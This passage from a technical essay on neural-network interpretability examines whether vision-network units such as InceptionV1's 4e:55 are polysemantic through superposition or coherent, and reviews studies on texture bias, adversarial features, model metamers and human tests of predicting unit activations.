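The last three rows show what goes wrong when features appear together. A cat and a car together come out at half strength, a faint car next to a cat disappears, and the later layer can't distinguish an image with all three features from an empty one.

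Someone who inspected unit 1 would find cats and cars among its exemplars, much as in 4e:55. Looking for what they have in common would be pointless, since the two features share the unit only because of the triangle's orientation. Rotating the triangle by 180° leaves every read-out the same, but unit 1 then responds only to teapots. Under superposition, then, we learn very little about a feature from the other features that share its unit. This is why the hypothesis led many researchers to look for directions instead of units, using dictionary learning, as *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) did in InceptionV1's early layers.

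(The example simplifies one thing. Its units can be negative, while ReLU removes negative values from the units of InceptionV1, so a real layer would need extra units or offsets to achieve the same.)

### When overlapping features pay off

Superposition is only worthwhile if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most images. Suppose that each of the three features appears independently in a share p of images, and count an image as an error if any read-out is wrong. A layer without superposition could give one unit to cats and one to cars and ignore teapots. It would then fail on every image with a teapot. The overlapping layer fails whenever two or more features appear together:

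```
separate units     p
overlapping        3p²(1 − p) + p³  =  3p² − 2p³
```

With p = 0.01, the layer with separate units fails on 1% of images, and the layer with overlapping units fails on 0.03%. With p = 0.5, both fail on half of the images. If the features are more common than that, the overlapping layer fails more often.

There also have to be more useful features than units, which is plausible for InceptionV1. Its layer mixed4e has 832 units, while ImageNet has 1,000 classes, each with its own parts and textures. Interference can be much milder in a layer of that size than in the toy example, because two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√832 ≈ 0.035, compared with 0.5 for the triangle. The layer can represent dozens of active features without too much interference, but not hundreds, since the errors add up to about 0.17 with 25 other features active at full strength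 and 0.69 with 400.

Convolution also reduces interference between features that share a unit, because a layer has a separate set of values at every position. A cat on the left of a photograph and a car on the right interfere only if both affect the same entry of the feature map. This helps less in late layers, where receptive fields are much larger.

The argument shows that a network would gain from overlapping its features under certain conditions, and toy networks do overlap them, but neither proves that a particular unit is polysemantic because of superposition. In InceptionV1, the main evidence was a single circuit described in *Zoom In*. One layer had a fairly clean car detector, and in the next layer the car feature seemed to spread across several units that mainly detected dogs. *Zoom In* interprets this as the network forming a pure feature and then storing it among unrelated ones.

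### Other causes of mixed responses

Superposition is one possible cause of polysemantic units, and researchers have often treated the two as the same thing. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways to get such units without superposition. In the simplest, a layer has enough dimensions for every feature but stores the features in directions that don't line up with its units. The rotation experiment in Network Dissection created this situation deliberately. A network may also encode features non-linearly. For instance, a unit might output 1 for a cat and 3 for a car, so its value distinguishes the two. Finally, combinations of units may carry information that doesn't divide into separate features.

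A unit may also respond to different things because they are related in meaning. In 2021, OpenAI researchers found many such units in a version of CLIP whose image network is a much enlarged ResNet-50. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* describes one that responds to a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. These images share hardly any shapes or colours, so the unit would count as polysemantic if judged by appearance alone, but anyone who knows the character can see the connection. By contrast, Mu and Andreas's unit responds to cradles, buses and fire escapes, which are unrelated in meaning but all have vertical rails.

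### A V shape in cats and cars

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejected the explanation he had helped to establish six years earlier. He had seen the exemplars for unit 4e:55 hundreds of times. Then, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, he spent a few seconds wondering what one thing they might all show, and a V seemed the obvious answer.

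The unit responds to both a cat's face, which narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle, which also comes to a point. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes, and reports that rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* mentions the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives two objects that do not activate the unit, a dobermann's face and a snail's shell.

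Cammarata originally wrote that 4e:55 was a V-shape neuron and not a cat and car neuron. He revised the essay on 30 October. As Head Topics describes the change, the unit still detects cats and cars, and the V is the feature they share. This claim is weaker than the original because if the unit detected only Vs, a description of it could leave out cats and cars. If it detects V-shaped cats and cars better than other Vs, calling it a cat and car neuron was incomplete but not wrong.

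Cammarata also counts more than a hundred units in InceptionV1 that respond to a pose, such as the direction in which something points, across cars, dogs and other objects. A pose unit looks polysemantic to anyone who describes images with nouns, so Cammarata recommends trying to describe a unit without naming any kind of object. He also disputes the circuit from *Zoom In*. Superposition requires some later unit to read out the stored feature, as the cat read-out does in the toy example. Cammarata reports that nothing in InceptionV1 reads the combination of dog units that supposedly stored the car feature, and says he knows of no second published circuit of the same kind.

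He attributes most apparent mixing to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a unit starts with one pattern and branches into neighbouring ones. His clearest example is a language model neuron that detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". When he retrained InceptionV1 and followed the units that were hardest to interpret, he found that they branched too far, though still into adjacent patterns.

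Cammarata's best evidence is probably the retrained networks. Almost none of the units in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. He says 99–100% were after he added later improvements in architecture and kept the size and training data the same. If a shortage of units had caused the mixing, it should have remained. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that a smaller network will pack more unrelated things into each unit, but he found coarser concepts instead. For example, a smaller network had one unit for all cars, where a larger network had separate units for different kinds.

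The last layer may be easier to interpret than earlier ones, though. Its 1,024 units feed directly into the scores for 1,000 classes, so a unit there can come close to detecting a single class, with little need to respond to others. Intermediate layers such as mixed4e have to represent parts and shapes for all the classes. Cammarata describes the improved network as broadly legible throughout, but the figure of 99–100% is for the last layer and depends on what counts as easy to interpret.

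### How loose a single meaning can be

The main objection is to that standard. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, IBTimes UK reports. Several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review.

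Each step in the growth of the "iy" neuron makes sense, but the two ends of the chain have nothing visible in common. A person who had learned from examples that the neuron detects "iy" would not predict that it also responds to "do it yourself". A unit with three branches is therefore no easier to predict than a unit with three unrelated features, unless the person knows the branches. A long enough chain can connect almost any two things, so the claim that a unit represents "one idea that branched" can't be proved wrong unless it limits the chain's length.

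Still, the cause of a mixture matters. If the branches grew out of each other, a researcher who knows one of them has some idea where to look for the next. With superposition, knowing that a unit responds to cats doesn't help the researcher discover that it also responds to cars. Better architectures might reduce overgrowth, but a shortage of units would persist in any architecture of the same size. Cammarata could be right about the cause of mixed responses, and Nanda could also be right that many units have more than one meaning.

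Nanda also worries, according to Hindustan Times, that it may be possible to make sense of some of what a neuron does but still hard to guarantee a complete picture. This applies to the curve detectors too, since the evidence showed that a second function would have to be rare but didn't rule one out.

### Evidence from language models

Much of the argument since October has been about language models. In a preliminary audit of one such model, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) have one main function. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. Neither figure is about convolutional networks, but Shone and Dunlap's method would be useful for studying them.

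Shone and Dunlap, in a study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron contributes to answers about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs seem unrelated, but the program is called John the Ripper, and the neuron adds the name John to both answers.

The same could be true of 4e:55. Its outgoing weights are identical for every image, so a given activation has the same direct effect on later units whether a cat or a car caused it. If those weights mainly support later units that also depend on which way an object points, the unit has one role. If they directly support both cat and car classes, other units must distinguish cats from cars, as the superposition account predicts.

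Shone and Dunlap's result is weaker evidence against superposition than it may seem. Superposition works best when unrelated features rarely occur together, so it is compatible with a neuron rarely making two unrelated contributions at the same moment. A better test would be whether a neuron makes unrelated contributions for different inputs. Their finding that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers doesn't test this, because it compares places in the network rather than inputs.

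Other recent studies measure how few neurons a language model needs. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) replied to Cammarata's group that larger models need more neurons for each piece of text, but a smaller share of their total. Sparsity makes a network easier to study, but it does not show that each active neuron has one meaning.

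### What to show the unit next

For 4e:55, the two accounts make different predictions about images that nobody has used to form either of them. The test needs to vary the shape and the object separately. The activations below are invented, but they show the pattern that each account would produce:

| Image | V shape only | Cats and cars only | V-shaped cats and cars preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
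| Cat or car with a V outline | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cat or car with a rounded outline | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Other object with a V outline | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Other object with a rounded outline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three columns match in the first row, which is probably where the unit's strongest exemplars come from. A person could study hundreds of these exemplars without learning which account is right. This may be why the exemplars supported opposite conclusions in 2020 and 2026.

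The examples reported so far cover the table unevenly. The dobermann and the snail belong in the last row, where every account predicts a weak response. Foxes and bullet trains have a V outline, but a fox's face also resembles a cat's, and the nose of a train resembles the front of a car. The pool table and the flames are better evidence for the V if they activate the unit about as strongly as cats do. The most informative additions would be cats with round faces and cars seen squarely from the front. Researchers could also use image-editing models to change the outline of one cat's face without changing its eyes, whiskers or fur.

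The legs, third on the original list, also need an explanation. Two legs set apart form an upside-down V, but a unit that responds to a V in either orientation is less specific than the name suggests. If legs activate the unit only when they converge downwards, that supports the V interpretation, and Cammarata's retelling leaves this case out. If any furry leg activates it, the unit responds to at least one thing besides a V.

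The person choosing the images can also bias the result. Someone with Vs in mind will look for Vs and may never try the stimulus the unit prefers. Neuroscientists have the same problem. In Harvard's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’*, Binxu Wang warns that calling a neuron a "cat neuron" because it responds to a cat can be a trap, since people chose the test images using their own visual intuitions. Wang and Carlos Ponce instead used a generative model and let the responses of neurons in the primate visual system guide the choice of the next images. The equivalent for 4e:55 would be to run feature visualization from many different photographs.

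### Weak activations

A unit's strongest activations are the easiest to explain, but they may be a small part of its output. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 at 0.5% of positions and 1 at another 20%. The strong responses contribute 0.005 · 10 = 0.05 to its average activation, and the weak ones contribute 0.2 · 1 = 0.2, four times as much. An explanation that fits only the strong responses leaves out most of what the next layer receives from the unit.

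If 4e:55 is a V detector, its weak activations should come from blunt, partial or faint Vs, just as edges and angles weakly activate a curve detector. If superposition is responsible, they should come from many unrelated things, because many features will have directions that overlap slightly with the unit's. If branching is responsible, they should be something between these, coming from things related to the main pattern. Cammarata acknowledges that the share of units with a single function depends on how weak an activation one counts. He finds that including weaker activations mostly adds related things and seldom changes whether a unit makes sense, but his examples of this are neurons in language models.

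*Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* discusses an activation function that made more language-model neurons interpretable but may have made other features harder to find, possibly by pushing them into small activations. The architectural changes in Cammarata's retrained networks are different, but they could have the same effect. If a network's strong activations become cleaner, researchers still need to check whether the mixing has gone or has only moved to weaker activations.

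### Weights into and out of the unit

In a convolutional network the weights into a unit are available, so researchers can check how it arrives at a response. Two simple rules would both give 10 for a V-shaped cat and for a V-shaped car:

```
separate features    a = max(0, 10·cat + 10·car)
shared shape         a = max(0, 10·left + 10·right − 10)
```

Here "cat" and "car" stand for earlier channels that detect cat parts and car parts, and "left" and "right" for channels that detect the two sloping sides of a V. Each is 1 if its pattern is present and 0 if not. Setting "cat" to zero in the upper rule eliminates the response to cats but leaves the response to cars at 10. Setting "left" to zero in the lower rule eliminates both responses. This intervention doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what cats and cars have in common.

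Its weakness is that real units have hundreds of inputs, and the strongest may themselves be polysemantic. The curve detectors were an easier case because the layers before them contain mostly edges and lines. Cammarata's hundred or so pose units may help with 4e:55, since some of them could be earlier steps in building a V detector.

The weights out of the unit matter just as much for his claim that nothing later in the network uses the hidden car feature. One can test this by comparing every later unit's weights with the combination that supposedly stores the feature. A unit whose weights match would be evidence for superposition. If no single unit matches, superposition becomes less likely, though several later units might still use the feature together.

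### The ease of finding a common theme

People can find something in common between almost any two pictures. Suppose an observer can think of 200 themes, such as "pointed", "shiny" or "symmetrical", and each fits 30% of objects at random. Two unrelated objects both fit a given theme with a probability of 0.3² = 0.09, so they share 18 themes on average. A cat and a car therefore almost certainly share a theme, whether or not the unit responds to it. With six unrelated objects, the chance that at least one theme fits them all falls to about 14%, but it rises to about 52% if the observer can think of 1,000 themes.

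The V reading covers six kinds of object, which counts in its favour. But the calculation assumes the objects were on the list before anyone thought of the theme. If someone found the flames and the pool table by searching the unit's activations for Vs, they are much weaker support. The opposite bias is also possible. An observer who believes that networks store unrelated things together has no reason to keep looking for a connection, and Cammarata says he was in that position for years.

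A fair comparison would fix both descriptions in advance, give some people only the words "V shape" and others only "cat faces, car fronts and cat legs", and ask everyone to predict which of two new images activates 4e:55 more. The better description is the one that yields more correct predictions. The two could also be combined to see whether "V shape" adds anything to the list. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Cammarata's companion paper on language models, includes tests of this general kind, which measure how well a description predicts when a neuron will be active.

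They also compare neurons with random directions, and image studies need this control just as much. The strongest patches for Zhou and colleagues' random mixture of units all contained heads, so a meaningless direction can look convincing. Researchers could show observers sets of exemplars from real units, from random mixtures and from several units shuffled together, without telling them which is which. If observers found a satisfying theme in half of the shuffled sets, the V in 4e:55 would need much stronger evidence than its exemplars.

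## How the network's task and human vision pull features apart

Superposition and branching would both make a unit hard to understand by making it respond to several things. But a unit may also be hard to understand because it responds to a single pattern that people can't see, or can see but wouldn't think of using. Training allows this because it rewards any pattern that helps the network match the labels.

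### What the task requires

A network that reads handwritten digits has to separate ten classes, all made of strokes on a plain background. An 8 differs from a 3 mainly because its left side is closed, so a few units that detect short curves provide much of the information needed to tell the digits apart. These units are easy to describe, and the images contain no colour or surface texture that harder-to-describe units could detect.

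ImageNet's 1,000 classes include about 120 breeds of dog. A unit that detects dogs doesn't help tell the breeds apart, since they have the same parts in much the same arrangement. The network needs patterns that differ between breeds but stay consistent across changes in pose and lighting, such as the texture of the coat or the length of the muzzle relative to the skull. Picking one of 120 breeds takes as much information as the answers to 6.9 yes-or-no questions, compared with 3.3 for picking one of ten digits, and the network must also establish that the image shows a dog.

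The kind of image matters too. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, trained networks on 75,471 sketches, on 37,322 colour photographs of animals, and on ImageNet. They limited the theoretical receptive fields in the last convolutional layer to between 11 and 227 pixels. Small fields reduced accuracy much more for sketches than for animal photographs. They then froze a network with small fields and trained a second network on its feature maps. Shuffling the positions in those maps reduced accuracy sharply for sketches but only slightly for animal photographs.

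This makes sense because a sketch contains only lines and their arrangement, while a patch of fur or feathers already narrows down the animal. Within ImageNet, some classes depended on arrangement far more than others. The same network may therefore contain some units best described by an arrangement and others best described by a surface texture, much as networks trained on scenes developed different detectors from networks trained on objects in Network Dissection.

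### Texture, local shape and whole shape

People and networks can also rely on different patterns in the same image. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) measured this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* by combining the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. They made 1,280 of these images from 16 categories and showed each one to people for 300 milliseconds. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG16.

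One likely reason is that classifying ImageNet images hardly requires recognizing whole shapes. BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 restricted to small patches of the image, and they ignore how distant patches are arranged. The table shows how often the correct label was among a network's top five predictions. Stylized-ImageNet repaints every photograph in the style of a random painting, so texture no longer predicts the label.

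| Network | Largest patch | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9×9 | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 17×17 | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 33×33 | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-50 | whole image | 92.9% | 79.0% |

A network can reach 70% accuracy on ordinary photographs using only patches of 9×9 pixels. Training on stylized images raised the share of ResNet-50's decisions based on shape from 22% to 81%, so the architecture can use shape when the task requires it.

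Later studies have questioned the test. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the score is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When convolutional networks could answer with any ImageNet class, they named the shape in only 4% of the original images and the texture in 21%, so about three quarters of their answers named neither. People also had trouble with the textures. Agreement among 88 participants was 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

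With cleaner images of shapes and textures, Kim and colleagues measured a texture preference of 0.49 for ResNet-50, compared with 0.77 on the old test. However, their images show shape and texture separately, and a network could recognise both equally well that way but still rely on texture when the two conflict.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, avoided the conflict by removing one kind of information at a time. They cut images into a grid and shuffled the pieces, smoothed away texture, or removed colour. Twenty people and twelve networks then classified the results. The table gives the share of their original accuracy that they kept:

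| | Shuffled 3×3 | Shuffled 6×6 | Smoothed | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP (a transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the shape of an object's parts rather than of the whole object. By their own measure, the smoothing left about half of the texture, so the 80% may understate how much ResNet-50 depends on texture. But both studies suggest that older networks depend heavily on small patterns. A person who sees a row of birds in a unit's exemplars may therefore conclude that the unit detects birds when it responds to a few edges or a patch of feathers.

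The same study also trained ResNet-50 on other kinds of image. Networks for medical images depended more on colour, and networks for satellite and aerial images depended more on texture. Texture is a sensible cue for recognising a field or a residential area from above.

On the original test, newer models' choices are closer to people's. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues found in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) that CLIP's image transformer chose the shape about 60% of the time, and models that answer questions about images did so 53–74% of the time. The only models they knew of that matched people were classifiers built from image generators. But standard vision networks in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) still mostly followed texture.

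A preference for shape also doesn't mean that a network uses shape as people do. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) made pairs of pictures from the same 16 square patches, arranged, for example, as a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A model scores on a pair only if it recognises both pictures. Training on stylized images greatly increased the share of decisions based on shape but barely improved this score. The best of the 86 models were transformers trained without labels or with captions, and they scored nearly as well as people.

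### Patterns that predict the label but are invisible to people

People can at least see texture. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, studied patterns that they can't. An adversarial example is an image with changes too small for people to notice that nevertheless make a network misclassify it. Ilyas and colleagues argue that these changes often work because they alter patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, they distinguish:

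```
useful            average of  y · f(x)  is above 0

robustly useful   average of  min over δ of  y · f(x + δ)  is above 0

δ   any change to the image small enough to be allowed
```

Suppose the task is to separate dogs from cats, and two features each output 1 for "dog" and −1 for "cat". The numbers are invented:

| Feature | Agrees with the label | Usefulness | After the worst small change |
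|---|---|---|---|
| Long muzzle | 90% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Faint pixel pattern | 95% | 0.9 | −1 |

Ordinary training favours the faint pattern because it is slightly more useful. The muzzle is better only for someone who cares about robustness or has to understand the network.

To show that such patterns exist in real datasets, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. Take a photograph, for example of a frog, and pick another class at random, such as "truck".
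2. Change the pixels very slightly until an ordinary network classifies the image as a truck. People still see a frog.
3. Label the image "truck" and add it to the new training set.
4. Train a new network on this set and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

The new network reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, compared with 95.3% after normal training. On a reduced version of ImageNet, it reached 87.9%, compared with 96.6%. If the small changes were meaningless, it should have done no better than chance, which is 10% for CIFAR-10.

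A little visible information could have leaked into the labels in step 2. In a second version, the old class therefore determined the new label, so that, for example, every frog was labeled as a truck. Visible patterns now pointed to the wrong answer, but accuracy was still 43.7% and 64.4%.

This is strong evidence that networks can learn to classify from patterns people don't notice. But *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes adversarial examples that instead exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights, a possibility Ilyas and colleagues allow for. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of the patterns people miss are small details that occur together with visible patterns, which may make them easier to interpret than they first appear.

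A unit may respond to a pattern that people cannot see. If that pattern occurs on its own, the unit's exemplars can look unrelated even though the unit is entirely consistent. If it occurs alongside something visible, people may predict the unit's responses correctly from the visible part and never learn what the unit responds to. Feature visualization may not help, since Ilyas and colleagues warn that its regularisers hide patterns the network uses.

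### Images that a layer treats as equal

A network can also discard different information than human vision does. Vision scientists call two lights metamers if they look identical but contain different mixtures of wavelengths. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made the equivalent for networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. Their model metamers are images that produce nearly the same activations in a chosen layer as a natural image does.

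The 3×3 edge filter from the first section shows how this is possible. It subtracts the left column from the right, so both of these patches give 1.5:

```
faint edge            noise

0   0.2   0.5         0.1   0.9   0.9
0   0.2   0.5         0.3   0.0   0.2
0   0.2   0.5         0.0   0.6   0.8
```

Matching a whole layer constrains an image more than matching a single unit, because the image has to match every unit at every position. But the constraint loosens with depth, because once a layer has discarded a difference between two images, no later layer in a simple chain can recover it. The last convolutional layer of VGG16 has 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 activations, fewer than the 150,528 numbers in its input, and ReLU sets some of them to 0.

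To make a metamer, Feather and colleagues started from random noise and changed the pixels step by step until the layer's activations matched those for the photograph. They accepted the result only if the activations matched far more closely than those for two random photographs and the network assigned the metamer and the original photograph to the same class. People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories.

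They tested ten image networks. Metamers from early layers looked much like the original photographs, and people recognised them. Recognition fell with depth and was close to chance (6%) at the last stages, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks still classified the metamers correctly.

Texture bias doesn't explain this, because training on Stylized-ImageNet made the metamers no easier to recognise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data, helped considerably but didn't close the gap. A smoothness penalty of the kind used in feature visualization helped less. This suggests that such penalties can make a network seem closer to human vision than it is.

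Other networks also failed to recognise most late-layer metamers, and those they did recognise tended to be ones people recognised too. Much of what a late layer discards is therefore specific to that network, so the task can't require discarding it.

However, the test is asymmetric because it uses the network's activations to find images on which the network and people disagree, and nobody can do the same with a human brain. In an earlier comparison, the result depended on whether people or a network selected the images. According to *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020), Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs to the smallest fragment that people could recognise. Cropping slightly further reduced recognition by 0.71 for people but only 0.14 for machines. When a network selected the fragments, the drop was fairly large for the network and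 small for people.

Metamers also differ from any photograph, so people may still be able to predict how some units in a late layer respond to photographs, even if that layer responds the same way to a bird and a patch of noise. But metamers show that a description of a unit may work on photographs and fail on other images.

### Quick judgements and the depth of a layer

In *How Deep is the Feature Analysis underlying Rapid Visual Categorization?*, Eberhardt, Cader and Serre (2016) found that agreement with human judgements rises and then falls with layer depth, even though late layers support the most accurate decisions. They showed 281 people grey photographs for 50 milliseconds each and gave them half a second to decide whether each one contained an animal. They also trained a simple classifier to make the same decision from the activations of each layer in AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19.

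People were right 77.4% of the time on the animal task. Classifier accuracy rose with depth in all three networks, reaching 95.0% at the top of VGG16, or 97.0% after further training on the task. Eberhardt and colleagues then compared each classifier's confidence about an image with how many people got it right. The correlation began to fall at about 70% of the depth of each network. For the version of VGG16 with further training, it peaked at 0.383 in the layer conv5_2. The correlation between different samples of participants was 0.74.

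They conclude that people may rely on patterns of intermediate complexity when they have to respond quickly. "Intermediate" here is still late in the network, since conv5_2 is the second-to-last convolutional layer of VGG16. The top of the network did better than people on snakes, worms and camouflaged animals, while people did better on typical pictures, such as a cat looking into the camera. More time to respond made people more accurate but didn't shift their agreement with the network towards later layers.

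The result suggests that people, at least at a glance, don't use the patterns that bring a network from good to excellent accuracy. It concerns decisions based on a whole layer, so it doesn't show that single units in conv5_2 are the easiest to understand.

### Whether people can learn a network's categories

People might still be able to learn such patterns from examples. *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* (Laina, Fong and Vedaldi, 2020) tested this on image groups from SeLa and MoCo, two methods that each divided ImageNet into 3,000 groups without using labels. Participants saw ten random images from a group and picked which of two new images also belonged to it. Others read a short human-written description of the group instead of seeing the ten images. Altogether, 25,829 people took part.

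The researchers also calculated a group's purity, which is 1 if all its images have the same ImageNet label and lower if they have many. The table gives the share of correct answers for some levels of purity. The wrong image came either from a random group or from the most similar one:

| Groups | Ten images, random alternative | Ten images, similar alternative | Description, random alternative |
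|---|---|---|---|
| SeLa, purity 0.3–0.4 | 71.8% | 55.3% | 84.2% |
| SeLa, purity 0.5–0.6 | 97.2% | 71.8% | 94.3% |
| MoCo, purity 0.3–0.4 | 89.8% | 56.8% | 78.3% |
| MoCo, purity 0.5–0.6 | 96.5% | 62.5% | 96.5% |
| ImageNet classes | 99.0% | not tested | 95.6% |

Groups with a purity of 0.5–0.6 don't correspond to any one ImageNet label, yet people learned them almost as well as real classes. For example, one method separated beach volleyball from indoor volleyball, which ImageNet doesn't distinguish. So a poor match with existing labels is weak evidence that people can't understand a network's category.

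The least pure groups show more about why people fail. For MoCo, people did better with examples than with descriptions, so they could learn something the descriptions didn't capture. The opposite was true for SeLa. Laina and colleagues explain that some groups consist of blurry or grainy photographs, which a description such as "low quality photo" points out. People who saw only the examples presumably looked for a common object.

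These are groups of images, not units, and the examples were random members rather than the strongest ones. But the same two tests would work for a unit if we used a threshold on its activation to choose the images in its group.

### Three reasons for a low score

Suppose that people do badly when they try to predict what activates a unit. The unit may be mixed, with several unrelated patterns. It may respond to one coherent pattern that people can't perceive. Or people may perceive the pattern but have no word for it, which should mainly lower their scores on tests that use descriptions. An experiment could tell these apart by giving four groups of people different material for the same unit:

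- all of its exemplars together
- exemplars from one cluster, after a program has sorted them by their activations in an earlier layer
- a written description by someone who has studied the exemplars
- exemplars and test images in which a program has amplified faint detail

Each cause predicts a different set of results:

| Cause | All exemplars | One cluster | Description | Amplified detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
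| Mixed unit | low | high | low, unless it lists every pattern | low |
| Pattern people can't perceive | low | low | low | high, if the pattern was too faint |
| Pattern without a word | high | high | low | high |

In the second group, at least the test image that activates the unit must come from the same cluster as the examples. Sorting can also make the test easier for any unit, because images within a cluster resemble each other. Researchers would need to repeat the test with random mixtures of units and check that sorting helps more with real units.

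Amplification helps only with faint or fine patterns. Other patterns may be visible but too complicated to learn from a few examples, and several hundred trials with feedback would test these better. SeLa's blurry photographs suggest another possibility, that people can see a pattern but don't notice it. A high score with a description and a low one with exemplars would indicate this.

Adversarial changes are limited evidence about whether people can understand a unit. If an invisible change switches a unit off, the unit is sensitive to something people can't see, but it may also respond to a visible pattern. In an ordinary network, a large share of the units could be sensitive to both.

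### Complexity that the task requires

A unit that helps separate two similar dog breeds may get a low score from people who can't tell the breeds apart themselves. Laina and colleagues similarly note that picking out one breed is much harder when all the other images are dogs. In such cases the score depends on the participants' knowledge, and a dog breeder might do better with the same unit. It would be odd to count a low score against the network, whose task was to separate the breeds.

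To judge fairly how well people understand a unit, researchers need a baseline from the network's task. They could show the same people ten correctly labeled photographs of one breed and ask which of two new dogs belongs to it. A score of 65% on both the breeds and the unit would mean the unit is no harder to understand than the distinction it helps the network make, but if people score 95% on the breeds and 65% on the unit, difficulty telling the breeds apart can't explain the lower score.

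We can also check whether an equally accurate network could use simpler units. For some kinds of complexity, it clearly could. Rotating AlexNet's units eliminated most of the nameable ones but left accuracy almost unchanged, so the task didn't require the less nameable units. Similarly, if a late layer ignores something that other accurate networks don't, the task didn't require the layer to ignore it.

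Texture and invisible patterns carry real information about the label. ResNet-50 classified 76.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly after ordinary training but only 60.2% after training on stylized images alone, although some of the drop occurred because the network had not trained on real photographs. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) notes that removing non-robust features also reduced accuracy on natural images, and asks whether people would use these features if they could recognise them. People may well use a pattern that still predicts the label in new photographs. Such a pattern is a legitimate feature for classification, but it is unsafe where someone might tamper with the images, and it doesn't help a person check the network's decisions by eye.

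## Whether people can predict what a unit responds to

Researchers drew opposite conclusions from the same exemplars of unit 4e:55, so an expert's reading of such images is weak evidence about a unit. Stronger evidence comes from having many people predict how strongly a unit responds to new images and counting how often they are right. Most such evidence on intermediate units comes from three studies by overlapping teams in Tübingen, Germany.

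### One trial

In the standard test, a person sees twenty images at once. Nine reference images on the right activate a unit very strongly, and nine on the left activate it very weakly. Two new photographs, the queries, appear in the middle, one from the top of the unit's activation range and one from the bottom. The person picks the query they think activates the unit more by clicking a confidence rating from 1 to 3 next to it, and then learns whether they were right.

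Borowski and colleagues found that easy units often separated clear kinds of object, such as food from cats. For such a unit, the references on the right might show nine dishes, those on the left nine cats, and the queries a bowl of soup and a kitten. A participant could pick the soup without knowing anything about neural networks. Zimmermann and colleagues asked which query matched the references on the right better, without mentioning units in the question.

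Seeing the weakly activating images as well makes the pattern easier to find. Borowski and colleagues measured activations before ReLU, so the lowest values can be negative. For the edge filter from the first section, the photographs with the highest average response would be dark on the left and bright on the right, and those with the lowest would be the other way round.

Any single photograph could mislead, so the researchers build several trials for each unit. Zimmermann and colleagues used ten per unit and collected three answers to each. They ranked ImageNet's training images by how strongly each one activated the unit, then took references from the top 180 and queries from the next 20. They did the same at the bottom of the ranking. Each set of nine references had one image from each of nine groups, which kept the trials about equally informative.

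### How many correct answers beat chance

Someone who guesses is right half the time. With 30 answers per unit, the probability of a high score from guessing alone is:

```
20 or more correct    53,009,102 / 2^30  =  0.049
21 or more correct    22,964,087 / 2^30  =  0.021
```

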